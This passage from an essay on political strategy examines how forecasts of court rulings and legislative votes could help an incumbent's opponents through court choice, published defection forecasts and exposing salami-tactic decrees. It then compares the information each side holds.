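The ban also doesn't cover the Constitutional Council, the court that matters most for an incumbent's laws, because Parliament wrote it into the codes for administrative and ordinary courts. The main obstacle to predicting how the Council's nine members will vote is the lack of published votes.

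### Opponents with the same models

Litigants can already buy forecasting tools. Stiglitz cites Lex Machina, which advertises predictions of case outcomes, and Trellis, which sells information about individual state trial judges. A group that wants to challenge a decree could use such tools to choose the court, the plaintiff and the legal argument.

If ten courts could hear a challenge to a decree, and their chances of striking it down range from 10% to 60% with an average of 30%, well-advised opponents will file in the court with the 60% chance. The incumbent then has to design the decree for that court rather than the average one. Appeals reduce the advantage of choosing a court, as does the US Supreme Court's 2025 ruling that limited judges' power to block a policy nationwide. The opponents' choice is also subject to the optimizer's curse, since the highest estimate may be partly due to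 an error in the model.

An incumbent can benefit when opponents have the same forecasts, if its decrees are safer than opponents would otherwise think. Suppose winning a lawsuit against a decree is worth ten times what it costs to bring, so opponents sue if they see more than a 10% chance of success. Without a model, they might overestimate a 5% chance as 15% and sue, and they would win one such case in 20. With an accurate forecast, they would not sue, and the decree would survive every time. However, they could also use the model to find a decree that looks safe but has a 30% chance of falling, and they would challenge it.

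Opponents may sue for reasons other than a good chance of winning, such as delaying a measure, attracting attention or changing the law. A movement that relied too heavily on forecasts might never bring a case like *Brown v. Board of Education*.

An opposition party could use a model to find wavering members of the governing party, and publishing the results could change the vote. Suppose three of the governing party's senators dislike a bill, but each will vote against it only if two others do. Each believes the other two are loyal, so a forecast of no defections comes true. If a newspaper credibly reports that all three are wavering, they may all defect, and the newspaper's forecast comes true as well. Party leaders would also read the report, and might pressure one senator enough to keep all three in line.

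Forecasts might help most against salami tactics by showing where a series of small steps is likely to lead. Suppose a government issues a 90-day decree that it can renew four times, and a court has a 97% chance of upholding each renewal. If the first 90 days go unchallenged, the decree has an 89% chance (0.97^4) of lasting 450 days. If a journalist published that figure, the government would find it harder to present the decree as short, and challengers could ask the judges to treat it as a 450-day decree from the start.

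The judges might still consider only the 90 days in front of them. A warning about where a series of steps will end is useful only if someone has an acceptable way to act on it, and even judges who foresee that end may uphold each step, as they do in Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model.

### Where the incumbent keeps an advantage

Forecasting systems are now cheap enough for both sides to have equally good software, but they would still have different information.

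| Information | Incumbent | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Published rulings, votes and speeches | Yes | Yes |
| The content and timing of the next step | Yes | Only after an announcement or a leak |
| Government files on judges and officials | Yes | No |
| Allies' private doubts | Partly, since allies hide them from the incumbent | Sometimes, if allies confide in them |
| Arguments and early rulings in a lawsuit | Too late to design the step | In time to plan an appeal |

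The incumbent can compare many drafts in secret before announcing one, and opponents have to respond to that one. The opponents start later but can forecast better, because by then they have seen the measure, the lower court's reasons and perhaps the judges' questions, which Stiglitz's model relied on heavily.

The value of moving first depends on how much the incumbent can do before anyone responds, and it is greatest for steps that a later ruling can't easily undo. President Yoon kept his plan for martial law secret and moved first, but South Korea's legislators voted it down less than three hours later.
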